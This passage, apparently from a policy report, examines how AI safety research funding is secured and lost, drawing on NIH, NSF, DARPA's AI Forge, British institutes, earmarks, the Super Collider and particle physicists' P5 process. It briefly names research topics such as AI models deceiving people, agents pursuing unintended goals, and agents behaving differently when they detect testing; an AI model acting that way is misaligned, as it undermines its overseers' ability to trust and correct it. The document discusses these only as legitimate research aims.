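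Lasker's defenders can reply that politicians mostly chose the subjects and scientists chose the projects. According to Brookings (2023), Congress weighs health needs when it funds each institute, and peer reviewers look for scientific promise. Naming institutes after diseases also helped to win money. Sampat repeats a story that after a congressman asked, "Whoever died of microbiology?", the Institute of Microbiology became the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

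Later research gives this reply some support. Sampat describes a study which found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more private patents, about half of them for diseases outside the funding institute's main area. Another study found that funding broadly followed deaths and hospital stays. Patents are a narrow measure of good science, and neither study can show what scientists would have done with the same money without political direction, though without it they would probably have had much less money. The arrangement did least harm when Congress named a broad problem and let reviewers choose the experiments, and a champion of AI safety research could do the same.

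## Champions inside agencies and ministries

James Shannon, NIH's director, worked for an administration that wanted a smaller health budget than Fogarty did, yet he helped Fogarty write the report recommending a larger one. Officials like Shannon can also be champions, and they have some tools that legislators lack.

Officials write an agency's budget request before Congress sees it, so they can add a programme to the request without first persuading any legislators. They can also protect one programme while others shrink. For 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIST's funding by 54 per cent but raise its AI spending from $56 million to $73 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

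Once a program has funding, officials decide which topics to advertise and who judges the applications. A call for ways to detect deception by an AI model will attract different proposals from a call for "trustworthy AI", and specialists in computer security will rank them differently from engineers who build medical devices. Officials can also ask for results that someone outside the field will use, which may matter most in the long run.

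### How agencies gain independence

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), studied three American departments between 1862 and 1928. He calls an agency autonomous when it does what its own officials want and politicians go along with it, even though they would have preferred something else. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture reached that position, and the Interior Department mostly did not. Carpenter's explanation has three parts:

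- The agency's officials have aims of their own, which differ from those of politicians and organised interests.
- They have the skill to carry out those aims.
- Several different groups outside government believe in that skill, so politicians pay a price for overruling the agency.

Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, shows how an official can build a constituency from inside an agency. From 1902 he fed common preservatives to young volunteers, whom newspapers called the "poison squad", and recorded how ill they became. He also spent years building alliances with state food chemists, doctors and women's clubs. These groups had little in common, so Congress could not dismiss them as one lobby. In 1906 it passed the Pure Food and Drug Act and gave his bureau much of the work of enforcing it.

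Wiley's freedom had limits. After food companies complained about his rulings on additives, President Theodore Roosevelt appointed a board of outside scientists in 1908 to review them, and Wiley resigned in 1912. Carpenter's comparison with the Interior Department makes his theory more convincing than success stories alone would, but three departments are a small sample. The successful officials also often had decades to build a reputation, while officials in charge of AI safety research have had a few years at most.

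### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's 2023 grant programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, funded research into ways of guaranteeing that machine-learning systems are safe. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. The agency's computing directorate issued the call for proposals, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 (NSF, 2023). In June 2024, NSF announced $10.9 million in awards to 11 projects (Cooper, 2024).

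NSF has since archived the call, and no third round seems to have followed. The agency put its own money into the first two rounds, so the foundation's grant led to more research than it paid for, but NSF apparently did not make the programme permanent.

NSF has not explained why, though the change of president in January 2025 may have contributed. Carpenter's third condition suggests another reason. The programme's known supporters were a foundation and some computer scientists, and no hospital, bank or military command was waiting for the results. The grantees had little reason to protest either, since NSF grants usually run for several years and theirs had just begun.

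### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a system within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (making a model resist deliberate attacks). It chose the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the American military, to lead the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as collaborators.

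DARPA had funded similar work before, through its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, and a later programme that developed defences against inputs designed to fool a model. DARPA programmes are designed to end after a few years, and their managers usually leave after three to five years. An official there can start a programme quickly but will rarely still be there to defend the work ten years later.

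The new programme is called AI Forge. Its guide for researchers, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff. This is the spillover argument again, with national security as the reason to care. The research topics would be familiar to any AI safety researcher. One is secure environments for running AI agents, on the assumption that an agent may have learned goals its operators never intended. Another is how to test agents that may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

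DARPA invited researchers to contribute to AI Forge less than a year after the programme was promised, and did so without a new authorising law. It brought eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence bodies to a workshop in January 2026, and in June it asked universities what they could offer. Matthew Marge, the DARPA official who runs the programme, wrote in a letter to researchers that he expected projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more (Marge, 2026, *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*).

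Awards have been slower to appear. In August 2026, *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, listed 129 universities and no active projects. It gave a cap of $1.5 million, plus computing costs, for a year-long project in the first round. By November the site had a second set of challenges and a fourth subject, assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. But its home page, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, mentioned no awards, 16 months after the Action Plan.

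AI Forge has better-placed allies than Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had. Military commands want reliable systems, and DARPA tells companies on the *AI Forge* web page that taking part will strengthen their standing in national security. More than a hundred universities have shown interest, although most will probably win nothing.

These allies may also narrow the research. A governing council picks the winners, and 11 of the programme's 13 government sponsors are military or intelligence bodies. A project on how chatbots affect teenagers would have little chance of winning. But DARPA expects researchers to release their results under permissive open-source licences, so people outside the military should be able to use them.

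Other work under the Action Plan has received far more money. NSF announced $100 million for five AI research institutes and a central hub, and presented the awards as part of the plan. The institutes' subjects include drug development, materials and mental health. If the hub took only a small share, each institute would receive more than ten times the AI Forge cap, though over a longer period.

### What NSF asked for in 2027

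The president's 2027 request would give NSF $4 billion, 54 per cent less than in 2026. AI would lose 32 per cent, according to *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026), but would still do better than most subjects. The computing directorate, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, would lose 63 per cent compared with 2025.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes $655 million for AI and calls it a "Frontier Initiative", a label for fields of the highest strategic importance. The overview cites American leadership, scientific discovery and economic growth as reasons for the funding. Its passage on AI does not mention safety, interpretability or robustness. The closest item is a plan for test beds where researchers can evaluate AI systems before putting them to use.

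NSF may still spend money on safety, since it is a partner in AI Forge and its reviewers can fund a good safety proposal under a general AI heading. But if NSF dropped all of that work, the overview's AI figure would not change, and a legislator reading the overview would see nothing to object to.

### Britain, where ministers decide

British support for AI safety research began with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, whose government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Britain now has three main programmes.

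| Programme | Who runs it | Money | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | The science and technology department | About £66 million a year in 2025 | Testing advanced models, in-house research and some grants |
| Alignment Project | The institute, with companies, foundations and other public bodies | £15 million at its launch in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 | Outside research on making AI systems do what people intend |
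| Safeguarded AI | The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | £59 million over several years | Mathematical methods for proving that an AI system will stay within set limits |

The institute also gave 20 outside projects up to £200,000 each in the first round of a separate scheme on risks to society. The Alignment Project's partners include Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of its money comes from companies whose models the institute tests.

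Ministers can easily withdraw money. Within weeks of taking office in July 2024, Keir Starmer's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It said the Conservatives had never set the money aside. Parliament did not vote on the decision. Ministers revived the Edinburgh machine in June 2025, again on their own authority.

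The institute survived, but in February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and turned its attention towards crime, weapons and national security. The Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American institute in 2025. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the president ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence". The American institute, CAISI, is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In both countries, new leaders kept the organisation and changed how they described its purpose. Governments of either party seem able to accept security as a justification, though it leaves less room for risks that involve no enemy or criminal.

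Andy Burnham, a later prime minister, called on November 30, 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Closing the institute after this public call would embarrass him. But he was proposing international principles, and the institute's money still depends on what its department and the Treasury agree in a spending review.

ARIA has firmer legal protection, because the 2022 act of Parliament that created it prevents ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years. ARIA's own leaders could still end its Safeguarded AI programme if they thought other research more promising.

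### How far executive support can be trusted

Executive support is faster than an ordinary budget request. Sunak's government went from a taskforce to a working institute in about seven months, whereas an American agency that wants a new budget line normally starts work on the request more than a year before the money is due.

Funding can also disappear without a vote, and sometimes without an announcement. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that nearly $1 billion in NSF grants was stuck by July 2026, and that when House members asked about it at a hearing, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said he did not know the details. At the same hearing, he pledged $5 billion from NSF, NASA and other agencies for the use of AI in science. The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees,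 rather than peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund, though Kratsios said merit would still decide NSF awards. If the rule takes effect, appointees could greatly help AI safety research or shut it out, depending on whether they support it.

An agency can also lose its champions to a reorganisation. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They might gain influence there, but CAISI would lose people who knew its work and could argue for it.

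Congress offers some protection against all this, mainly for large sums. It refused most of the president's science cuts for 2026 and may do so again for 2027. A House subcommittee has proposed $7 billion for NSF that year, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), an article from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. But defending NSF's total does not protect any one programme inside it, and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems lapsed while Congress was defending that total.

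An American programme that begins with an official's support therefore needs support from legislators before that official leaves. AI Forge could use its first projects to give a military command or a hospital a tool worth keeping, then ask appropriators to fund the programme by name, with a minimum sum. In Britain, no subcommittee can restore funding after a cut, so the nearest equivalents are a multi-year funding settlement and other departments that rely on the institute's tests and would complain to the Treasury if the tests stopped.

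## Universities and local benefits

A research grant also pays local salaries and equips local buildings, so legislators can defend it without caring about the science. In September 2025, business leaders from 35 states went to Congress to ask for level research budgets. The Massachusetts leaders brought a study that found research funding supported 81,300 jobs in their state, according to Axios' *Boston-area biz leaders urge Congress to save research funds*.

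Local interest can outweigh a legislator's general opinion of universities. Republicans have criticised universities as elitist and out of touch, but they sponsored $230 million more in university earmarks than Democrats did between October 2021 and September 2023 (Aguilar-Smith, 2026, *Democrats and Republicans approve university earmarks just not the same way*). The University of Maine system received $51 million in earmarks for 2026, although President Trump had frozen millions of dollars for the state in a dispute over transgender athletes. Maine's Susan Collins, the Senate Appropriations chair, had requested $45 million of that for a health science complex. Jerry Moran, the Kansas Republican who led the responsible Senate subcommittee, told the Washington news outlet NOTUS (2026) that "there was no conversation about the politics of the university".

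The protection has limits. No Ivy League university received an earmark in that bill, and Columbia, which New York's legislators had often helped before, got nothing after its public fights with the president.

### What lobbying for earmarks achieves

Academic earmarks go to a named university without peer review. They began in the late 1970s, when Tufts University hired two lobbyists to help it get a centre for research on nutrition and ageing. The annual total grew from less than $17 million in 1980 to nearly $1.7 billion in 2001, almost a tenth of federal funding for university research. Congress later suspended earmarks for ten years but has since restored them, and colleges and universities received about $2 billion in earmarks for 2026.

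*Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2006) is the best-known study of what universities gain by lobbying for earmarks. An earlier draft (de Figueiredo and Silverman, 2002) describes the data, which cover 2,382 non-profit institutions from 1997 to 1999. The average institution that lobbied spent about $126,000 a year and received $1.92 million in earmarks.

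Dividing the second number by the first would exaggerate the effect of lobbying. A university with an attractive project may lobby harder and also be more likely to get money whether or not it lobbies. The economists therefore looked for "instruments", which are things that change how much a university lobbies but should not affect its earmarks in any other way. They used two:

- **The university's overhead rate**, which is the percentage it adds to federal grants for buildings and administration. A higher rate makes an earmark more valuable and leaves more money for lobbying, and legislators are unlikely to know what the rate is.
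- **The previous year's lobbying**, which strongly predicts this year's. Congressional staff told the economists that old lobbying has no effect on new decisions.

The second instrument is less convincing, because a lobbyist who gets to know a senator's staff one year probably benefits the next.

In the published version, a 10 per cent increase in lobbying brought 2.8 per cent more earmarks if the university's representative sat on the House Appropriations Committee, and 3.5 per cent more if one of its senators sat on the Senate committee. Other universities gained little or nothing.

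Suppose a university spends $200,000 on lobbying and receives $5 million in earmarks. Some of that money would have come anyway, so the average of $25 per dollar spent overstates the return on lobbying. If the university spends another $20,000, the study's estimates imply an extra $140,000 in earmarks, or $7 per additional dollar, if its representative sits on the House committee. If its senator sits on the Senate committee, the estimates imply an extra $175,000, or $8.75 per additional dollar. If it has neither, the extra spending may bring in nothing.

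The 2002 draft reported much larger average returns on each dollar a university spent on lobbying: $20 to $36 if it was represented by a House committee member, and $11 to $17 if by a Senate one. But the draft estimated that one more dollar of lobbying would return only $1.00 to $1.29, so the two versions differ on how much a university would gain by lobbying more. In both versions, lobbying pays only when the legislator can secure the funding.

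Committee members sent more money to the universities they represented even when nobody lobbied them, and about 95 per cent of those universities did not lobby at all. A field that wants local support should therefore consider where its laboratories are as well as how well it lobbies.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, built in an oval tunnel more than 50 miles long. President Reagan approved it in January 1987, and the Energy Department invited states to compete for it. The winner could expect about 5,000 construction jobs, at least 2,500 permanent jobs and a laboratory with an annual budget of about $270 million. Physics Today's *Amazing Race*, published in May 1988, counted qualifying bids from 25 states. It also reported a common view in Congress that the department had delayed naming the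 winner until after the November election because support would fall once the winner was known.

Texas won the contest to host the Superconducting Super Collider a few days after George Bush, a Texan, won the presidency. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who lobbied for the collider, recalled in The New York Review of Books that a senator had told him all hundred senators supported it before the site was chosen, but only two would afterwards. Weinberg thought this was nearly right, and he saw several members of Congress change sides after their states lost.

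The votes show a different pattern. The table draws on the congressional vote database Voteview, the Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Money to Build Super Collider*, and later reports from the same newspaper and the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1989 | House | 330 | 93 | Los Angeles Times |
| May 1990 | House | 309 | 109 | Voteview |
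| July 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | Voteview |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | Los Angeles Times |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | Voteview |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 | AIP |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | AIP |

Eighteen months after Texas won the site, nearly three-quarters of the House members who voted still supported the collider. Support collapsed between 1990 and 1992 as the price rose, with the site unchanged. The official estimate was $4.4 billion when Reagan approved the project, $5.9 billion two years later and $8.3 billion two years after that. By 1993 it was about $11 billion.

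AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) also blames poor accounting, the lack of foreign contributions and the pressure to cut the budget deficit for the project's defeat. New members elected in 1992 opposed the project by 81 to 32, but it would have lost in the House even without their votes, by roughly 200 to 110. Texas had also lost much of its influence, since Bush was no longer president and two of the state's most powerful legislators had left Congress. Science's *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reported a poll of House members who had changed sides since 1992. Most cited the deficit and said they still approved of the project.

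The small size of most local benefits helps to explain why those members felt free to vote that way. The collider laboratory boasted of placing 20,000 orders worth nearly $800 million in 46 states, an average of only $40,000 each. Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) concluded that most orders were too small to persuade legislators that their voters would gain. One exception was a large magnet factory planned for Hammond, Louisiana. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the collider, defended the project to the end.

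The space station had many of the same problems as the collider but survived the same year. According to AIP, it survived because it supported far more jobs in far more places. Local benefits affected how many members of Congress would lose something by cutting the collider, though they probably did not decide when it lost majority support.

An AI safety programme would have an advantage over the collider because it could have several sites from the start. The collider could have only one, so every other bidder lost. Holding a national contest for a single AI safety centre would remove that advantage.

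### Where AI safety researchers work

The best-known academic AI safety groups are in a few states, at universities such as Berkeley and Stanford in California, MIT in Massachusetts and Carnegie Mellon in Pennsylvania. Some of these groups depend heavily on philanthropy.

Public money has reached more places. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme made awards in Wisconsin, Illinois and Nebraska as well as in coastal states, including Virginia. In 2023, NSF and NIST also gave $20 million to an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland, whose partners include Morgan State and George Washington universities. Trustworthy AI is broader than AI safety, and much of the institute's work concerns public participation and governance.

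AI safety groups tend not to be in the states whose legislators have the most power over the budget. The four Republicans who led the committees and subcommittees behind the 2026 bill came from Maine, Oklahoma, Kansas and Kentucky. None of those states has a well-known AI safety group, though all four have universities that could house one.

A $20 million annual programme could reach many more districts without dividing all its money into tiny grants. For example, it could spend $16 million on four institutes, each with a lead university and three partners in other states. The 16 campuses would receive an average of $1 million each, enough for a small team.

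Another $3 million would pay for 50 fellowships of $60,000, one in each state. Fellowships are a cheap way to bring people into the field, but fellows leave after a few years and few others in the district would notice if the scheme closed. The last $1 million could buy computing time for researchers at smaller universities. This might help their work a lot, but remote access, like that offered by the national AI computing resource, creates few local jobs.

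NSF already supports research in states that win little of its funding, through a programme called EPSCoR. Maine, Oklahoma, Kansas and Kentucky qualify. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress gave EPSCoR $250 million for 2026, so a call for AI safety proposals that used 2 per cent of that would provide $5 million.

### What universities ask for

Universities lobby hard for research, but mostly for earmarks or for science budgets as a whole. De Figueiredo and Silverman found that the leading 50 to 100 research universities and their associations lobbied for the budgets of agencies such as NSF, while nearly everyone else who lobbied wanted earmarks. Their data are more than 25 years old, but the division seems to have lasted. The University of Colorado's summary of the 2026 bill covers agency totals first, then overhead costs. Eight associations of universities and research institutes have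 worked together on a new way to calculate those costs, and Congress said in the 2026 bill that their proposal deserved further consideration.

Universities have good reasons to avoid lobbying for a single field. Suppose a university wins 1 per cent of NSF's $7.2 billion research account, or $72 million. If the account grows by 3 per cent, the university can expect about $2 million more, spread across many departments. It could get the same $2 million by winning a tenth of a new $20 million AI safety programme, but it might win nothing. If Congress took the $20 million from chemistry and biology, the university's own chemists and biologists would object.

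In April 2026, House members asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's work on AI testing, security and interpretability (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). A university president whose campus had an AI safety institute would have a reason to support such a letter, and a local legislator would probably agree to speak with them.

### Local projects and CAISI in the 2026 bill

The 2026 Commerce, Justice and Science bill included more than $1.7 billion in local projects, at least 170 times CAISI's maximum of $10 million. The comparison is partly unfair because those projects included police equipment and weather research as well as university laboratories.

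NIST's own budget gives a fairer comparison. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $663 million in earmarks for local projects within the agency's $1.85 billion budget, or 66 times CAISI's maximum funding. These earmarks account for nearly all of the $690 million increase in NIST's budget that year, while funding for its own research fell by $13 million. According to Skinner, about 250 of the earmarks were for research, innovation and science education at universities and colleges.

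The pattern may continue. The House's draft for 2027 would cut funding for NIST's own research by 14 per cent and still provide $275 million for local projects (NIST, 2026).

Some of the 2026 earmarks were for AI, including $4.2 million to the University of Alabama in Huntsville for an AI research facility for space and defence, according to Citizens Against Government Waste's *The University of Alabama in Huntsville*. This one project's funding equals two-fifths of the most that CAISI could receive. CAISI's own staff do most of its work, so cutting it would directly harm very few districts.

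A university could likewise request an earmark for a laboratory to test AI systems, and it would have the best chance if one of its legislators sat on an appropriations committee. But a House member can make only 15 requests a year, so the laboratory would compete with local roads and police stations. Earmarks for universities are typically only about $1 million and often pay for equipment or renovation, according to Times Higher Education. Universities also have to win them again each year, and there may be none in a year when Congress passes only stopgap funding. An earmark could therefore equip a laboratory, but the university would need other money to pay its researchers.

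### Would spreading the money lower the quality?

Peer review is meant to send money to the best proposals, wherever they come from. If AI safety has only a few strong groups, a rule that spreads grants across the country will fund some weaker ones. Earmarks carry a greater risk of this because no scientist has to judge the proposal. Payne's *Do US Congressional Earmarks Increase Research Output at Universities?* (2002) found that earmarked money seemed to produce more papers, but of lower quality.

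Defenders of earmarks reply that peer review is also biased. Reviewers come largely from elite universities, and critics say these reviewers favour those universities and prefer safe projects to original ones. This is a reason to choose reviewers more carefully, but it does little to show that legislators would choose better projects.

NSF can spread money across states and still use its review to choose proposals. Suppose it receives 60 AI safety proposals and can fund ten. If it reserves three awards for states without an existing group, the proposals ranked eighth, ninth and tenth might lose to those ranked 12th, 17th and 25th. Little quality would be lost if the 25th proposal were nearly as good as the tenth, but in a young field the 25th could be much worse. NSF could set a minimum score and leave a reserved award unspent if no eligible proposal reached it.

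Partnerships would probably cost less still, because an experienced group could lead the research while a partner in another state hired and trained its own team. Some loss of quality may be worth accepting if it keeps the whole programme funded.

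## Professional societies and agreed research priorities

A professional society seeks money for its whole field, whereas a university lobbies for its own campus and has little reason to defend a programme whose grants go elsewhere. The society's members live in many congressional districts and can visit their own legislators as voters, and its staff stay in Washington from one budget to the next. It can also settle the field's disagreements in private and give legislators one ranked list of requests. Many societies instead ask for a larger total, because ranking upsets the members whose work comes last.

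INFORMS, the society for operations researchers, argues in *Science Doesn't Speak for Itself* (2026) that advocacy works in a crisis only if a society has built its contacts beforehand. INFORMS has an interest in saying so, but the American Physical Society acted on the same idea in 2025.

### The American Physical Society's campaign

The American Physical Society (APS) began to expect science funding cuts when Donald Trump won the 2024 election. It was already training volunteers in May 2025, when the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half and NASA's science budget by 47 per cent. According to Physics Today's *Advocating for science gains urgency* (2025), APS concentrated on 11 Republican senators with a strong interest in science, from Alabama, Alaska, Indiana, Kansas, Maine, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee and West Virginia. Senate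 appropriators Jerry Moran and Susan Collins represent Kansas and Maine, respectively.

About 100 scientists prepared for dozens of meetings with these senators' state offices, according to APS News' *After a year of strong APS advocacy, Congress protects funding for science* (2026). APS also drafted 52 letters with local figures, one for each state, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico. Members sent more than 14,500 copies, which would be about 4,800 people if each wrote to one representative and two senators. Others published 25 opinion pieces in local newspapers.

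In January 2026 Congress cut NSF's budget by 3.4 per cent and NASA's by 1.1 per cent, and kept funding for other science agencies level or increased it.

APS deserves some credit, but nobody can say how much. Charlotte Selton, who manages its advocacy programmes, told Physics Today that measuring success was impossible, though seven of the targeted senators sat on the committee and supported its bill. That is weak evidence, because APS had picked senators who already cared about science. Congress had also refused deep cuts before APS organised home-state meetings on this scale. Thomas (2018) reported in *DOE High Energy Physics Program Navigates Uncharted Budgetary Waters* that the first Trump administration wanted to cut the Energy Department's particle physics budget to $673 million for fiscal 2018, and Congress provided $908 million. Universities and business leaders were also lobbying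 in 2025. A comparison with similar senators whom APS did not target would be more informative, but nobody seems to have made one.

The victory covered only one year. The House's 20 per cent cut to NSF for 2027 would be unprecedented, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*. APS has responded by expanding the campaign and trying to recruit members of the public.

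This kind of campaign works well for defending a large budget, because physicists and chemists can sign the same letter. To protect a particular programme, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, researchers in a field have to tell legislators what they want most.

### How particle physicists agreed on a list

Twenty years after Congress cancelled their supercollider, American particle physicists had a reputation for being divided. Their budget was $796 million in 2009 and almost exactly the same in 2014. They spent about two years producing a plan.

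First, a division of the American Physical Society organised a year of meetings, known as Snowmass, to collect ideas without ranking them. Then the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), a group of 25 scientists, ranked the projects for the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. P5 worked by consensus and held three large public meetings and six town halls. It drew up plans for two tight budgets and one without a fixed limit, and published its report in May 2014.

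The panel asked physicists to give up a lot. Its chair, Steven Ritz, described the main changes in his *Briefing to Astro2020 about the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5)* (2019):

- The United States would not take a large part in a proposed collider in Japan.
- An international project would replace an American neutrino experiment that the previous panel had supported.
- The government would reconsider its research on muon accelerators and discuss ending a related experiment early.
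- Many other worthwhile proposals would get nothing.

The panel also wanted to raise construction's share of the budget from 16 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent. Physics Today's *Global cooperation is key to US high energy physics strategy* explains that the increase would be taken from the money for research and for operating existing facilities.

Before anyone had seen the panel's plan, Jim Siegrist, the head of the Energy Department's particle physics office, told researchers to support it even if their own projects lost. In his talk *High Energy Physics Program*, he quoted Ritz's warning that "bickering scientists get nothing". Physicists could complain freely to officials and the field's leaders, but Siegrist reminded them that blog posts were public. After the report came out, 2,331 people in the field signed a letter supporting it.

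At a House hearing in June 2014, members of both parties praised the physicists for agreeing, and the Republican chair, Cynthia Lummis, called the P5 report "a road map for success", according to *Upbeat Hearing on P5 Report* (AIP's FYI, 2014).

### What happened to the budget

The particle physics budget rose 28 per cent, from $766 million in fiscal 2015 to $980 million in 2019. In an Energy Department presentation, *High Energy Physics Budget Planning and Execution*, Stone (2019) called the plan "wildly successful". But 2015 was a low year, and funding for other sciences was also rising.

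Fusion research is a useful comparison because the same department funded it and its researchers were openly fighting with officials. In 2012 a panel of fusion scientists refused to say which of three large machines should close if money ran short. Cho (2014) reported in Science that a Democratic Senate aide called the field's next attempt at a plan "a failure". The table compares both fields with the department's whole Office of Science, using 2014 figures from Siegrist and Cho and 2018 figures from AAU's *Energy FY19 Funding Table*.

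| Budget | Fiscal 2014 | Fiscal 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | $797 million | $908 million | +14% |
| Fusion | $505 million | $532 million | +5% |
| Whole Office of Science | $5.07 billion | $6.26 billion | +24% |

Particle physics did better in funding than fusion but worse than the Department of Energy's Office of Science as a whole. The comparison with fusion is also rough, since much of the fusion budget went to an international reactor in France. And fusion scientists won some support despite their infighting. For 2015, the department proposed cutting domestic fusion research from $305 million to $266 million, but Congress provided $318 million.

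The plan had a clearer effect on how physicists spent their money. Construction and equipment projects took 29.5 per cent of the particle physics budget from 2016 to 2019, up from 14.1 per cent over the previous 20 years. Research spending fell from $361 million in 2014 to about $321 million in 2016. It rose to $357 million by 2019, but most of the increase was new money for quantum information science, according to Stone's figures. Many physicists therefore had less money for their own groups during the construction they had asked for.

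The next P5 report, in 2023, showed that a ranking guarantees little. Its top new project, a set of telescopes for studying the early universe, soon ran into problems with NSF's infrastructure at the South Pole. The panel also wanted $135 million a year for smaller programmes and research, and Procario (2024), in *DOE-HEP Response to P5*, thought a budget increase of that size very unlikely.

In August 2025, the Department of Energy terminated the committee that oversaw P5, and a single committee now does the work of six (McKenzie 2025, *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*). The department has also decided to merge its particle and nuclear physics offices, and AIP found it unclear how the new committee would represent the two fields. A society that runs its own ranking of research priorities would at least not lose it in a government reorganisation.

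### What the computing and AI societies ask for

Three established American societies could speak for AI safety research, but they mostly ask for money for computing or for science as a whole.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) represents computing researchers and their departments. In a 2025 CRA paper, Taufer and colleagues asked for full funding of the National AI Research Resource and of FASST, an Energy Department programme for AI in science and security. They listed seven things researchers do not understand about large AI models, including how to explain a model's decisions, prevent harmful attacks and align its behaviour with American values. Their closing recommendations included AI designs that are easier to trust and explain, but not a separate safety programme.

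The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society for AI researchers, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers all of computing, have often lobbied jointly with others:

- In March 2025, CRA and five other organisations asked Congress to protect research from funding freezes and cuts, in *Six Leading Computing Organizations Call on Congress to Protect the Nation's Research* (CRA, 2025).
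- In January 2026, AAAI, ACM and five others thanked appropriators for protecting science budgets and asked for money to train people in computing, in a letter posted by CASC (2026), a coalition of research computing centres.
- In May 2026, AAAI, CRA and ACM's US policy committee signed a letter, published by CRA (2026), defending NSF's social science directorate. The president wanted to abolish it, and COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) reported that the House bill took no position.

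None of the three appears to have asked Congress for a separate sum for AI safety research. Their caution makes sense, because most of their members work on other topics and might lose funding to a new safety programme. Requests for safety work have come from broader alliances. For example, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) reports that more than 80 organisations wrote in support of NIST's AI budget in 2024.

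The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is closer to the field but much younger. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that attended, observed that most participants were already committed to AI safety (*IASEAI '25*, 2025). The association does not appear to have put a budget request to Congress. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, recommended a $1.95 million grant to the association for general support (Future of Life Institute, 2026, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*). That could pay for a small Washington office for a few years, but the association would also need members willing to visit legislators in places like Kansas and Maine.

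AI safety researchers could get help sooner by joining AAAI's or ACM's policy work and asking for one specific item in the next joint letter, such as higher minimum funding for NIST's work on AI measurement. The other signatories would have to agree, so a modest request would have the best chance.

### Should NeurIPS find out what researchers agree on?

NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposes that the conference organise the search for agreement among AI researchers. The proposed model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors reach conclusions through discussion instead of voting. When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms and record dissent. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes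 that misstate the evidence.

Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials: a working group that meets throughout the year, a one-year track for papers on AI policy, and conference debates with surveys before and after. Researchers could start with technical questions that policymakers already face, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

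He expects many researchers to object that policy is not a scientific conference's business. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy and that its subject matter has always expanded. This answers the objection about scope but doesn't address the risk that a conference known for taking political positions would lose the trust that made its opinion valuable.

The influence of AI companies is a harder problem. These companies help fund NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this influence much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper reviews. But a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to someone else, and the conference has no such option because as a whole it depends on the industry whose regulation it would be discussing.

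Even a successful NeurIPS process would not produce a budget request. The IPCC informs policy without prescribing it, and many people at NeurIPS are not American voters. The conference could collect evidence and ideas, as Snowmass did for physicists, and an American society could then turn them into a ranked list of priorities.

### Could a divided field rank its requests?

Particle physicists argued mainly about which experiments to build. They had one dominant funder, and their machines were so expensive that they had to choose among them. AI safety researchers disagree about more basic questions. Someone studying how chatbots harm teenagers may think research on AI systems escaping human control is a distraction, and vice versa. Researchers who fear the same danger may still disagree about whether interpretability will ever be reliable enough to help.

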